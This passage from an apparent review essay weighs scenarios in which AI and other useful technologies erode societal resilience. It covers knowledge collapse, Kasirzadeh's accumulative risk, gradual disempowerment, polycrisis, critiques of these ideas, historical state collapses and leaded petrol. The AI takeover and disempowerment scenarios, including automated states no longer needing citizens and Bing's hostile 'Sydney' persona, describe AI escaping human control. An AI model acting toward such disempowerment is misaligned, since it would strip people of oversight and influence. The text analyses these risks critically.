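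These models fill a gap in Manheim's argument by showing how fallback knowledge could vanish while everything works and everyone chooses sensibly, but they are not evidence that it is vanishing. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the result depends. It probably varies a great deal, since licences, reputations and legal liability keep doctors, lawyers and engineers learning. The critical value of 4 is also specific to this model, and it changes when Acemoglu and colleagues loosen the link between private effort and public knowledge.

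The assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge is harder to defend. AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist, and AI systems also produce new mathematics. In a version of the model by Acemoglu and colleagues where AI does contribute, the trap is a low level of general knowledge rather than zero. Kallel and El Louadi argue that better AI could increase the common stock of knowledge if it discovers enough, or makes it easy enough for people to write up and share what they learn. People might also spend the effort they save on harder problems. But none of this guarantees that anyone would keep the particular skills needed when the AI is unavailable, and those skills are what matter for dependence.

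*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues of people who can work something out themselves, copy one another or copy an AI system. Easy copying gave the population no lasting advantage, a result known as Rogers' paradox, until people could override the AI and relearn for themselves after a copied answer had failed. That remedy requires failures that people can see and survive, and Manheim expects such failures to become rare. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar has no overlapping generations, and argues that including them would change its results about stability. Peterson's simulation also suggests that much depends on what one generation passes on to the next.

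Kallel and El Louadi identify a prediction that could settle part of the dispute. If the feedback is real, AI advice should eventually get worse in fields where it is widely used and people have stopped contributing to the shared knowledge it draws on. If the advice keeps improving there for long enough, the mechanism is wrong.

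## The argument that human influence could erode step by step

The models of knowledge collapse describe a single loss, but other researchers argue that many losses could add up until a society can no longer recover from a shock or its members no longer have much say in how it runs. Nearly all of this work concerns AI, because AI could take over the judging and deciding that earlier machines left to people.

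### A build-up instead of a single blow

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the "decisive" version, which she regards as the conventional view, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans) causes a sudden disaster. The standard example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It takes control of factories and power grids and kills the people who might switch it off.

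In the "accumulative" version, smaller disruptions weaken a society over time, until an event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. The disruptions come from many AI systems, each of which affects only part of society. These disruptions make one another worse, and society gradually loses its ability to correct itself. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor. She draws the process as a zigzag, because society may partly recover from some disruptions while it grows more fragile overall.

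Only the accumulative version could describe ordinary deployment, because a superintelligence that kills people to make paperclips is not doing what anyone intended. But Kasirzadeh's own illustration of the accumulative version includes a lot of crime. She calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement.

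The story is set in 2040. Deepfakes (convincing fabricated recordings) and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to engineer pathogens. People struggle to tell genuine documents, or even messages from friends, from synthetic ones. Democracies now watch their citizens much as authoritarian states do, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. These numbers are part of the story, not forecasts. The catastrophe then unfolds as follows:

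1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
2. The blackouts stop essential services, and financial markets that were already unstable crash.
3. People riot. Years of disinformation have left them too distrustful to cooperate in restoring order.
4. AI systems in health care and communications, whose errors used to be minor, fail in the unusual conditions.
5. Governments are too busy at home to organise a global response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

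### The same scenario without attackers

Much of this story is misuse, and some of it is malfunction. The table separates those parts from what ordinary deployment alone could produce.

| Part of the scenario | Needs an attacker, an abuser or a malfunction | Could come from ordinary deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Deepfakes and propaganda | Feeds and assistants that shift opinions while competing for attention |
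| Insecurity | Hacked devices, engineered pathogens | Dependence on connected devices, doubt about which records are genuine |
| Surveillance, trust and rights | Spying on opponents, deliberate discrimination | Legal data collection that leads people to censor themselves |
| Economy | Economic warfare between the blocs | Lost jobs, concentrated wealth, trading programs that amplify price swings |
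| Trigger | The cyberattack | None |
| Aftermath | Failing AI systems, opportunistic wars | Blackouts that halt other services, distrust that slows repairs |

Surveillance is a borderline case because a government that monitors its citizens may be using the technology as intended, but for a purpose the citizens would not call beneficial.

The right-hand column describes a weak society, but nothing in it makes the grids fail. In Liu and colleagues' terms, ordinary deployment provides the vulnerability and the exposure, but the hazard has to come from elsewhere, such as a severe solar storm. The scenario then supports the narrower claim that useful technologies could leave people unable to recover from a blackout that they would once have repaired. Even this claim needs an explanation of why the grids would stay down, because engineers would have a better chance of restarting them with no enemy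 involved.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but societies also recovered from it, and the connections between them carry help as well as harm.

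Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic. She calls for monitoring and for simulations to test the hypothesis. Her paper contains no such simulation, so it describes a possible mechanism without showing how strong it is.

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how human influence could erode without a triggering event. It first explains why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to run them, which creates an incentive to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without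 it.

People are both the workers and the customers in an economy. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70 percent of US output, and labour's share of output at around 60 percent for over a century. Coffee reaches a customer because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and the customer can pay for it because she also has a job. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. If AI could do nearly all mental work more cheaply, most people would lose their wages, and their spending would no longer guide what firms produce. Firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that did not. The shift could start before AI can do the work, because students and employers have little reason to invest in skills that they expect machines to have soon.

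States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that relies on educated workers and a motivated army has a reason to provide schools and political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order. AI could reduce the state's dependence on people if the state taxed AI profits instead of wages, automated its police and army, and used AI to draft and interpret its laws. Kulveit and colleagues point to a precedent in "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

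The argument about culture borrows from evolution. Beliefs and customs have always spread through people, so one that ruins its community tends to disappear with it. AI systems that create and pass on ideas would loosen this limit. The paper's example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies then adopted the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm and became famous because of people, but AI systems helped it persist.

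Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems can influence one another in harmful directions as easily as in helpful ones. States regulate markets and public opinion restrains states, but tobacco companies used their money to shape both laws and attitudes. Fixing a problem in one system can also make people rely more on another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people can still buy things, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. If the government regulates AI-made culture to protect them, it gains power over what they see and hear. Firms, states and individuals all have their own reasons to adopt more AI, so no system is likely to stay unaffected while the others change.

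Rentier states support part of this argument, but the pattern has exceptions. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Elections, courts and habits can evidently survive when a state gets a large income from sources other than its people, at least if they were established before the income arrived. But Norway still needed its people as workers, officials and soldiers, so it does not show what would happen if a state did not need them at all. Nobody has observed a society in which deliberate control was the only kind people had left. Such control might be too weak, as *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests, or it might be enough.

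### Prosperity without influence

Disempowerment is different from collapse and can even look like its opposite. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer while their share of economic and political power shrinks. They live on investments or government payments, crime falls, and public services improve. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems to tell them what the law is and how to change it. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better means than ever to make and share their art but little influence within the states around them.

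Such a society still has working institutions and feeds its people, so it has not collapsed. A permanent loss of influence could still be an existential catastrophe, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards the future it wanted. People might reasonably disagree about how bad that would be, and someone who cares mainly about comfort and safety could prefer such a society to the present one.

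Absolute disempowerment is closer to collapse. In this scenario, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs, even though the economy is rich by every usual measure. For this to happen, people would have to lose not only their wages but also the property, votes and legal rights they could use to reserve land and energy for themselves. Kulveit and colleagues describe how each of these protections might weaken, but the step from losing influence while remaining prosperous to going hungry is the most speculative part of their argument.

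Other writers sometimes merge disempowerment with Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats both as "gradual loss of control", an unintended result of interactions among many parties. In Chin's pathway, capable AI comes into wide use, workers lose their jobs, and people who cannot afford basic goods lose their autonomy. Chin points out that intervening at the source is hard because people want the capabilities that start the process.

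Chin offers the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010 as a precedent. One large sell order set off high-speed trading algorithms, and US share indices lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded in less than half an hour. Traders had taken years to automate the market, so the crash does show that slow adoption can end in sudden failure. But the market recovered almost at once, and, as Chin acknowledges, nobody lost their life or their autonomy. The crash is a better precedent for Kasirzadeh's trigger than for a loss of influence too gradual to notice on any single day.

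### How distraction could matter

These arguments need an explanation for why people would not stop the process once it began to hurt them, and distraction is one possible explanation. In his 2007 essay *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that markets will supply as much temptation as they can sell. A superstimulus triggers an evolved response more strongly than anything in the environment where the response evolved. A chocolate bar, for instance, has more concentrated sugar and fat than any food early humans could find.

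Yudkowsky begins with the deaths of at least three people who had played online games for days without rest, which he explains by competition between game companies. A company that makes its game 5 percent more addictive might win half of a rival's customers, so the rival has to make its own game more addictive too. Each company only wants to sell a good game, but together they keep making games harder to stop playing. The figures are illustrative, and the deaths are extreme cases.

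The mechanism is plausible, but it could cause societal collapse only if many people lost their attention at the same time, including those whose attention matters most, such as engineers, officials and voters. When customers want products that waste less of their time, competition also pushes companies to make them.

Lahlou (2025), in *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI*, defines societal cognitive overload as a state in which people, organisations and governments face more information and complexity than they can handle, and make worse decisions as a result. In one of his examples, a rule that a human must oversee an algorithm's decisions achieves little because the overseer has no time to check them. Overloaded governments could also regulate AI badly, and badly regulated AI could then add to the overload. Governments that cannot keep up may also leave matters to the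 market, where companies profit from holding people's attention.

AI could also reduce overload, and Lahlou suggests tools that filter and summarise information or help large groups find points of agreement. The loop therefore exists only if AI adds more to the overload than it removes. He offers no measure of overload for a whole society, and much of the research he cites is about individuals, who may be overwhelmed even when their society copes well by dividing the work.

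### When a crisis damages the response to it

*Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes such loops more generally. In a disempowerment spiral, a threat weakens people's ability to respond to it. Organised criminals who take over a city, for example, intimidate witnesses and bribe the police, and each success makes the next one easier. The article divides the ability to respond into reasoning (noticing a problem and working out what to do), implementation (doing it) and coordination (getting people to act together). Distraction would mainly damage reasoning, dependence would mainly damage implementation, and distrust would damage coordination.

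The article also argues that the point of no return comes well before the end, while people still have considerable power. A hypothetical government office shows how. It receives 90 new cases a month and can resolve 100. Unresolved cases take up staff time, because people call to complain, so every 10 cases in the backlog reduce the number it can resolve by 2. The backlog B therefore changes each month like this:

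B(next) = B + 90 − (100 − 0.2B) = 1.2B − 10

The tipping point is a backlog of 50. If an emergency leaves the office with 40 unresolved cases, it can still resolve 92 a month and clears the backlog in nine months. If it is left with 60, it can resolve 88 a month, which is 88 percent of its full capacity but slightly fewer than arrive, so it can no longer recover without help. The backlog then grows a little faster every month, and after 21 months the office resolves nothing.

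Now suppose that, with no backlog, distracted staff can handle only 92 cases instead of 100. The office still keeps up in a normal month, so nobody has much reason to worry. But the tipping point has fallen from a backlog of 50 cases to one of 10, so a far smaller emergency will start the spiral. Distraction could matter to a whole society in the same way, without causing any visible crisis of its own.

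A real office could borrow staff, simplify its forms or stop answering complaints, and a spiral occurs only if all such remedies fail. The forum article acknowledges that it has no tight argument that existential risks follow this pattern. Many of its examples also involve an enemy or a disease, such as HIV, which destroys the immune system that fights it. A useful technology is different because people welcome it. This might make them slower to respond, but they can also change or abandon a technology more easily than they can get rid of a virus.

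### Several harms at once

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Bales (2025) combines many of these ideas. A polycrisis is a set of crises that together do more damage than they would separately. In his model, AI will cause several kinds of harm, the harms will make one another much worse, and the total will amount to an existential catastrophe. He assumes that no single group dominates the world at the start, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI system pursues a goal as relentlessly as the paperclip maker.

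The harms interact mainly by weakening society's ability to deal with problems, and Bales describes four ways this could happen. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, just as COVID-19 at times left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Wealthy people could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, which would give them less reason to use their power to fix anything. Disinformation and rapid change could leave people unable to agree on what the problems are.

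His list of harms includes cyberattacks, biological weapons and accidents. Without them, the main remaining harms are unemployment and the concentration of wealth and power, both of which could come from AI that works well. These would be enough to cause unrest and make the wealthy indifferent. With fewer emergencies, people would be less likely to become exhausted, and their confusion would have to come from the pace of change rather than from lies. The model is therefore weaker when applied to ordinary deployment, and depends mainly on inequality.

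*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) shows that expected losses add up even if the losses tend to occur together. If two harms each have an expected cost of 10, the expected total is 20, whether they strike in the same year or in different years. The total is larger only if one harm raises the cost of the other, so the claim about interaction requires more than harms that coincide. Bales's mechanisms would meet this condition, because an exhausted or divided government handles the next problem worse, but only measurement would show whether the effect is large.

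Bales does not claim that a polycrisis is likely. He compares his method to that of NASA, whose planners study failures that are plausible enough to matter without first proving that one will occur. The comparison gives a good reason to investigate a scenario with very high stakes, but it is a weaker guide to action because NASA can test its components and learn from earlier missions. Bales also deliberately leaves out helpful interactions, though he accepts, for example, that a dramatic accident could lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. Because his scenario includes only things that go wrong, it can show how a disaster might happen but not how probable it is.

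### Would people resist?

The Czech philosopher Jedlička (2026) gives the fullest criticism of these arguments in *Why do we need social singularity?*, focusing on Kasirzadeh and on Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that they include only feedback that makes the danger worse. People in their scenarios see a catastrophe approaching and hardly react, whereas real people have organised against disruptive technologies. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, the Writers Guild of America used a strike to demand rules on AI.

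Jedlička also stresses that people act on what they believe about a situation, as when customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Belief in an approaching AI takeover might similarly provoke the resistance that prevents it. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in which the expectation of a technological threshold redirects society before anyone reaches it. He adds that a uniform worldwide slide is unlikely because the United States, China and the European Union have very different institutions.

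The criticism is partly overstated. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and describes a point at which stabilising feedback can no longer contain the process. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they discuss regulation, protest and revolution. They argue that these responses depend on power that people would be losing. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and revolts often succeed because soldiers refuse to shoot, but machines could replace both the workers and the soldiers.

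The timing of resistance therefore matters. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simplified model, inspired by economists' simulations, in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. If that is right, people would have the least reason to use their bargaining power when it was greatest. Jedlička's point about interpretation is a good reply, because people can act on what they expect, not only on what has already happened to them. The writers, for example, acted before AI had replaced them.

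Differences between countries also support his case. The loss of human influence would have to be global to be an existential catastrophe, so one large society that kept people in important roles might be enough to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues expect military and economic competition to put such a society at a disadvantage, but it would only need to survive, even if it fell behind.

Resistance may also make things worse. In Bales's model, unrest is one of the harms because it weakens the state's ability to solve problems. Jedlička expects that some conflicts could be violent and that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order for decades. He notes that the Luddites' direct impact was brief, and warns that societies that escaped earlier technological traps may just have been lucky. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a revolt interrupted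 them. His criticism is a reason to think a smooth decline less likely, but it does not show that a turbulent one would end well.

### Would there be time to adapt?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the change will be fast enough to overwhelm people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its economic effects to take decades. They argue that organisations, laws and habits change slowly even when inventions come quickly. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to reorganise their buildings and work. On this view, people will have time to learn what AI does badly, set rules for it and keep control of important decisions.

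Slow change is a serious difficulty for any scenario that relies on sudden mass unemployment, as Kasirzadeh's partly does. It is less of a problem for the gradual disempowerment argument, which depends on the direction of change and not on its speed. A slow loss of influence might even be harder to notice, much as Manheim worries that engineers could go several steps past the last safe point before anything breaks. Still, slow change would keep people necessary, and therefore able to bargain, for longer. It would also give countries time to try different rules and copy the ones that work. How much this helps depends on whether they use the time, which can't be predicted from forecasts about the technology.

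### Separate evidence for each link

Sienicki and Sienicki take no position on how likely these scenarios are. They ask for separate evidence that a disruption would spread, that attempts to contain it would fail, and that recovery would be impossible. They distinguish three permanent outcomes, which are extinction, a civilisational collapse that nobody can reverse, and a permanent loss of human influence. The total risk has two parts:

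P(permanent outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent outcome without a catastrophe)

Q is the chance that humanity avoids all three outcomes if a catastrophe occurs. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent and Q is 95 percent. The first part of the total risk is then 0.5 percent. If there is also a 2 percent chance of permanent disempowerment without any catastrophe, the total is 2.5 percent, most of it from the second part. Kasirzadeh's scenario belongs to the first part and relative disempowerment to the second. Showing that civilisation would recover from almost any disaster therefore answers only the first of these two arguments.

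By this standard, both arguments are weakest in showing that the harm would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Kasirzadeh explains how a blackout could lead to riots and wars, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. Some evidence supports the middle steps of the gradual disempowerment argument, since competition does push firms to automate and rentier states do tend to neglect their citizens. But its case for permanence assumes that states' automated police could prevent any revolt and that every important country would end up in the same position. Studies of chatbot conversations may show whether people hand over decisions to AI, but not whether they could take them back.

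The best reply is that proof of permanence would come too late to be useful. If the point of no return arrives while people still have most of their power, as in the government office example, a society that waits for proof will pass it. This is a fair argument for precaution, and governments can prepare for a permanent loss of control while researchers still require evidence before concluding that one has occurred. Kulveit and colleagues propose watching for earlier signs, such as AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Increases in these figures would show that people were delegating more. To show that people were also losing control, researchers would have to find cases in which people tried to reverse a decision and could not.

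## Historical comparison: past collapses and products that did harm in normal use

If useful technologies can bring a society down, some of the hundreds of states that have fallen in the past five thousand years might show how. Historians and archaeologists usually reconstruct a single case from texts, coins, skeletons and abandoned buildings. They can follow events closely this way, but they can rarely tell from one case which of many misfortunes was decisive. Other researchers compile databases of many states and look for patterns.

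*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) is the largest database of state lifespans. It gives start and end dates for more than 440 states between 3100 BC and 2021. Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, and an assistant merged several older sources to build it, including Seshat, a databank in which scholars record the features of past societies. They counted states because there is no agreed definition of a "civilisation" or a "society", or of when one ends.

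The dates show when a state ended, but not how much its people lost, so the list mixes complete breakdowns with coups that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another and with Rome's change from republic to empire. Kemp also left out 30 cases because their dates or their status as states were too uncertain, including some of the most famous collapses, such as the Maya, Minoan Crete, the Indus Valley civilisation and Rapa Nui (Easter Island). He hopes to add the reasons each state ended, but until then research on causes has to rely on case studies and theory.

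### Tainter's argument about complexity

The best-known theory comes from the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who defines collapse as a rapid, significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. Complexity here includes specialised jobs, layers of officials, and channels for information. In *Energy, complexity, and sustainability*, Tainter (2011) argues that societies mostly add complexity because problems force them to, not because they have spare energy. They seldom remove it, and they have to maintain each addition. People also tend to start with the solutions that need the fewest resources, so later ones need more and achieve less. Eventually a society uses most of its resources to maintain old solutions and has little left for a new emergency.

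*The Collapse of Complex Societies* (Tainter, 1988) supports this with modern figures. Between 1914 and 1967 the number of capital ships in the British navy fell by 79 percent, while the number of Admiralty officials and clerks grew from 4,366 to 33,574. (Tainter calls this an increase of 769 percent, but his figures make it 669 percent.) He found that administration grew similarly in private firms, which have a financial reason to avoid waste, so he doubts that self-serving bureaucrats explain it. American health care spending rose from 3.3 percent of national output in 1930 to 10.5 percent in 1982, while life expectancy rose only from 59.7 to 74.5 years.

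These figures show diminishing returns, which are not the same as harm. Americans may well have thought 15 more years of life worth the money, and medicine was not the only reason they lived longer. In another of Tainter's examples, a 10 percent improvement in an eighteenth-century steam engine saved more fuel than doubling the efficiency of a twentieth-century one, but the later engine was still much cheaper to run. Diminishing returns make a society fragile only if maintenance also uses up its reserves.

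Tainter thinks this happened in the western Roman Empire. *Theories and Models* (Roman, 2023), a review of collapse research, summarises the early part of the story. Rome's first conquests were so profitable that it could stop taxing its own citizens, but each new province needed soldiers and administrators, and later wars brought in less than they cost. In a passage headed *The Collapse of The Roman Empire*, Tainter adds that an empire living on each year's harvest had little in reserve, so emperors met military emergencies by putting less silver in the coins. These were almost pure silver under Augustus but less than 5 percent silver by about AD 270. During the third century's constant crises, emperors doubled the army, enlarged the government, paid for both with nearly worthless money, and commandeered supplies. These measures kept the empire together for a time, but made it more expensive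 to run without making it richer. Eventually the western provinces could not hold off the kinds of enemies that earlier emperors had beaten.

The eastern half of the Roman Empire had the same institutions and lasted until 1453, so rising costs alone cannot explain why the west fell, although the east was also richer and easier to defend. Tainter's theory is better at explaining why a society might become vulnerable than at predicting when, or whether, it will fall. In *Complexity, problem solving, and sustainable societies*, Tainter (1996) acknowledges that growing supplies of energy can keep a costly system going.

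The theory resembles Manheim's, since both describe sensible improvements that together weaken a society. But Rome mostly added soldiers and officials, not technologies that people forgot how to live without. Its fall is evidence that solutions can accumulate until nobody can afford them, which supports only part of the fragile world hypothesis.

### Rival explanations

Other theories blame exhausted soil and forests, invaders, natural disasters, or conflict between classes. Roman has much the same objection to all of them. The Roman Empire had survived barbarian attacks before, the Minoans had survived earthquakes, and farming societies had adapted to shortages since they began. Blaming the last attack or drought ignores the earlier ones that did no lasting damage. This is a good reason to ask what had weakened the society, but it does not rule out bad luck, because a society that withstood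 ten moderate droughts could still fall to an exceptional one. The objection also applies to Tainter's theory, since Rome had been growing more complex for centuries.

Kemp's account of collapse centres on inequality. In his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a "Goliath" is a set of hierarchies in which some people dominate others and control their labour and energy. Jehn (2025), in *The people's history of collapse*, summarises Kemp's account of how such a society falls. Rulers extract wealth from everyone else, and the growing inequality leads to corruption and fights within the elite. A trigger is then enough to bring down the weakened society, and it matters little whether that is a drought or a war. In this account, unlike in Tainter's theory, useful technology would be dangerous mainly when it helped a few people take more from the rest, which is close to Bales's worry about AI and inequality.

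*Cursed by inequality*, the Fairness Foundation's summary of a talk by Kemp, attributes every major collapse to inequality that weakened a society's resilience. That claim is too strong for the evidence. Nearly all large pre-modern states were very unequal, including those that lasted for many centuries, so finding inequality before each collapse doesn't show that it was the cause. Comparisons between societies are more useful. Jehn cites studies by the archaeologist Peter Peregrine, who found that societies with broader political participation coped better with disasters. Jehn also reports that Chinese emperors who extracted less kept their thrones for longer.

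Kemp also argues that collapse was often good for ordinary people, who escaped taxes and slavery. Written records hide this because elites wrote most of them. Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026), a review of the book, notes that 99.99 percent of the people who lived in these millennia are missing from the record. Skeletons are a less selective source, and in some places they show that people grew taller after a collapse. A reader of Jehn's article replied that height is a doubtful measure of welfare. Research on the Roman Empire suggests that people there ate better but grew shorter, because dense populations and long-distance trade spread disease. If so, prosperity did hidden harm, although that harm did not bring down the empire.

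### Do states grow more fragile with age?

Theories like Tainter's and Kemp's suggest that states should become more likely to fall as their problems accumulate. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, including Kemp, tested this in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), using 324 states from Kemp's database that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800. They excluded later states partly because some still exist and partly because modern states behave differently, according to Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023). They also checked their results against 291 societies in Seshat.

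The researchers used survival analysis, a method from medicine, to test whether states become more likely to end as they get older. For each age, they take the states that lasted that long and calculate what share ended soon afterwards. If the risk does not change with age, that share is the same for young and old states, as an earlier study of 42 empires had found. An average lifespan of 200 years does not show whether the risk rises, because a constant risk of 0.5 percent a year would also produce that average. The table compares this constant risk with a hypothetical one that rises steadily from 0.1 percent a year at a state's founding to 0.7 percent at age 200 and then stays there.

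| Age of the state | Chance of lasting another 50 years, constant risk | Chance of lasting another 50 years, rising risk |
|---|---|---|
| Newly founded | 78% | 92% |
| 100 years | 78% | 79% |
| 200 years | 78% | 70% |
| 300 years | 78% | 70% |

Scheffer and colleagues found that a state's risk of collapse rose for about two centuries and then levelled off, as in the right-hand column. A state that had survived for 600 years was apparently in no more danger than one that had survived for 250. By contrast, a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

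The researchers suspect that states lose resilience, so that shocks they could once have survived destroy them. One sign would be slower recovery from each crisis. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) gives the example of the Pueblo societies of what is now the south-western United States, which had crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 and took longer to recover each time. The team has not tested what causes the loss of resilience, but the candidates include inequality, environmental damage and conflict within elites.

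Gaps in the record could produce at least part of the pattern. States that fell within a few years left fewer traces. Kemp also excluded states whose institutions couldn't work without a charismatic ruler, such as kingdoms that collapsed when their founders died, which makes young states look safer than they were. The average lifespan also depends on what one counts. Kirkus Reviews' *Goliath's Curse* quotes figures from Kemp's book of 326 years for states in general and 155 for the largest, while reports of the 2023 study give about 200. The study is moderate evidence that vulnerability builds up over time, but it doesn't show whether technology contributes.

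### Has a useful technology ever caused a collapse?

The ordinary use of a useful technology was not the main cause of any well-documented collapse. Several cases come close, but in each, something else did much of the damage.

The Bronze Age kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean depended on one another for food and tin. Most of them had to import the tin they needed for bronze from far away, so a technology they used every day relied on trade they could not replace. When trade failed around 1200 BC, most of the kingdoms fell. However, raiders, a changing climate and poor harvests had all put pressure on trade, and historians have not shown that a shortage of tin came before these other troubles. In the western Roman Empire, dependence on trade made the collapse worse but did not start it. Regions that had specialised in one product suffered badly when the market for it disappeared.

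Irrigation in southern Mesopotamia is closer to a technology that did harm in normal use. Canal water raised the salty groundwater, which left salt in the fields as it evaporated. In 1958 Thorkild Jacobsen and Robert Adams argued that this salt had reduced harvests over several centuries and helped shift power north. Other scholars have since disputed their reading of the ancient yield records.

The Irish famine of 1845 to 1852 may be the best match, if one counts a crop as a technology. Potatoes fed more people per acre than grain, and about three million people came to depend almost entirely on them. Many grew a single variety, the Lumper, from pieces of earlier tubers, so their plants were nearly identical and equally vulnerable when a new blight arrived. About a million people died, at least another million emigrated, and the island still has fewer people than it had in 1841. This was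 a common-mode failure, and it meets the population part of the definition of societal collapse. But Ireland's political institutions survived, and the blight was an outside hazard. The blight killed perhaps 100,000 people in the rest of Europe, and poverty, evictions and inadequate relief from the British government explain much of why Ireland's death toll was so much higher.

*Peak civilization* lists lead poisoning among the many proposed causes of the fall of Rome. Romans used lead in water pipes and cooking vessels. A 2014 analysis of harbour sediments found that the pipes had raised the lead in the city's water about a hundredfold, though probably not to a truly harmful level. The eastern empire also used lead, yet it outlived the western one by almost a thousand years.

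The lack of a clear case is weaker evidence against the scenario than it might seem. The International Environment Forum, discussing Kemp's work, notes that earlier collapses were regional and that most people knew how to farm, so they could feed themselves when the state disappeared. Few past societies were dependent enough to test the argument. But modern connections also help societies recover. Jehn reports that arguably no state has collapsed for good since decolonisation, partly because other states step in. Scheffer said in a University of Exeter announcement that modern societies cannot expect to be "immune" to the mechanisms that destabilised older ones. This may be true of inequality and scarcity, but it leaves open how much modern trade, science and outside help protect societies.

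Modern products are better documented than past collapses, but they are examples of harm rather than collapse. Leaded petrol, CFCs and antibiotics all did serious damage while working as their makers intended.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a small dose of tetraethyl lead stops petrol from "knocking", which is uncontrolled burning that wastes power and damages engines. The leaded fuel went on sale in 1923 and allowed carmakers to build engines that got more work from each litre. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. In 1924 five workers died at a New Jersey refinery that was making the additive, and sales stopped. They resumed in 1926, after a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban. The physiologist Yandell Henderson had warned that the exhaust would poison the public too gradually for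 people to notice.

For decades, scientists paid by the industry did most of the research on leaded petrol. Robert Kehoe, medical adviser to the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive, insisted that the levels of lead then common in people were natural and harmless. The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged this in 1965 with evidence that the levels were far above natural ones. In 1979, when leaded petrol had been on sale for 56 years, the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman found that children with more lead in their milk teeth scored lower on intelligence tests.

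Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points. Estimates of deaths are much less certain. Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana estimated that lead caused 5.5 million deaths from heart disease worldwide in 2019, about six times as many as the Global Burden of Disease study attributed to lead that year. Both estimates include lead from every source, such as paint and batteries, so they cannot show how many deaths leaded petrol caused.

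The United States began to abandon leaded petrol in the 1970s, partly for a reason unrelated to lead poisoning. New cars needed catalytic converters to meet smog limits, and lead ruins the converters, so carmakers now wanted unleaded fuel too. Average blood lead levels in Americans fell by 78 percent between the late 1970s and about 1990. The change took longer elsewhere. Innospec, the last major producer of the additive, admitted in 2010 that it had bribed officials in Indonesia and Iraq to protect its sales. Algeria, the last country to sell the fuel for cars, stopped in 2021. Lead remains in city soil and in the fuel of many small aircraft, and people harmed by it as children cannot regain the abilities they lost.

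### CFCs and the ozone layer

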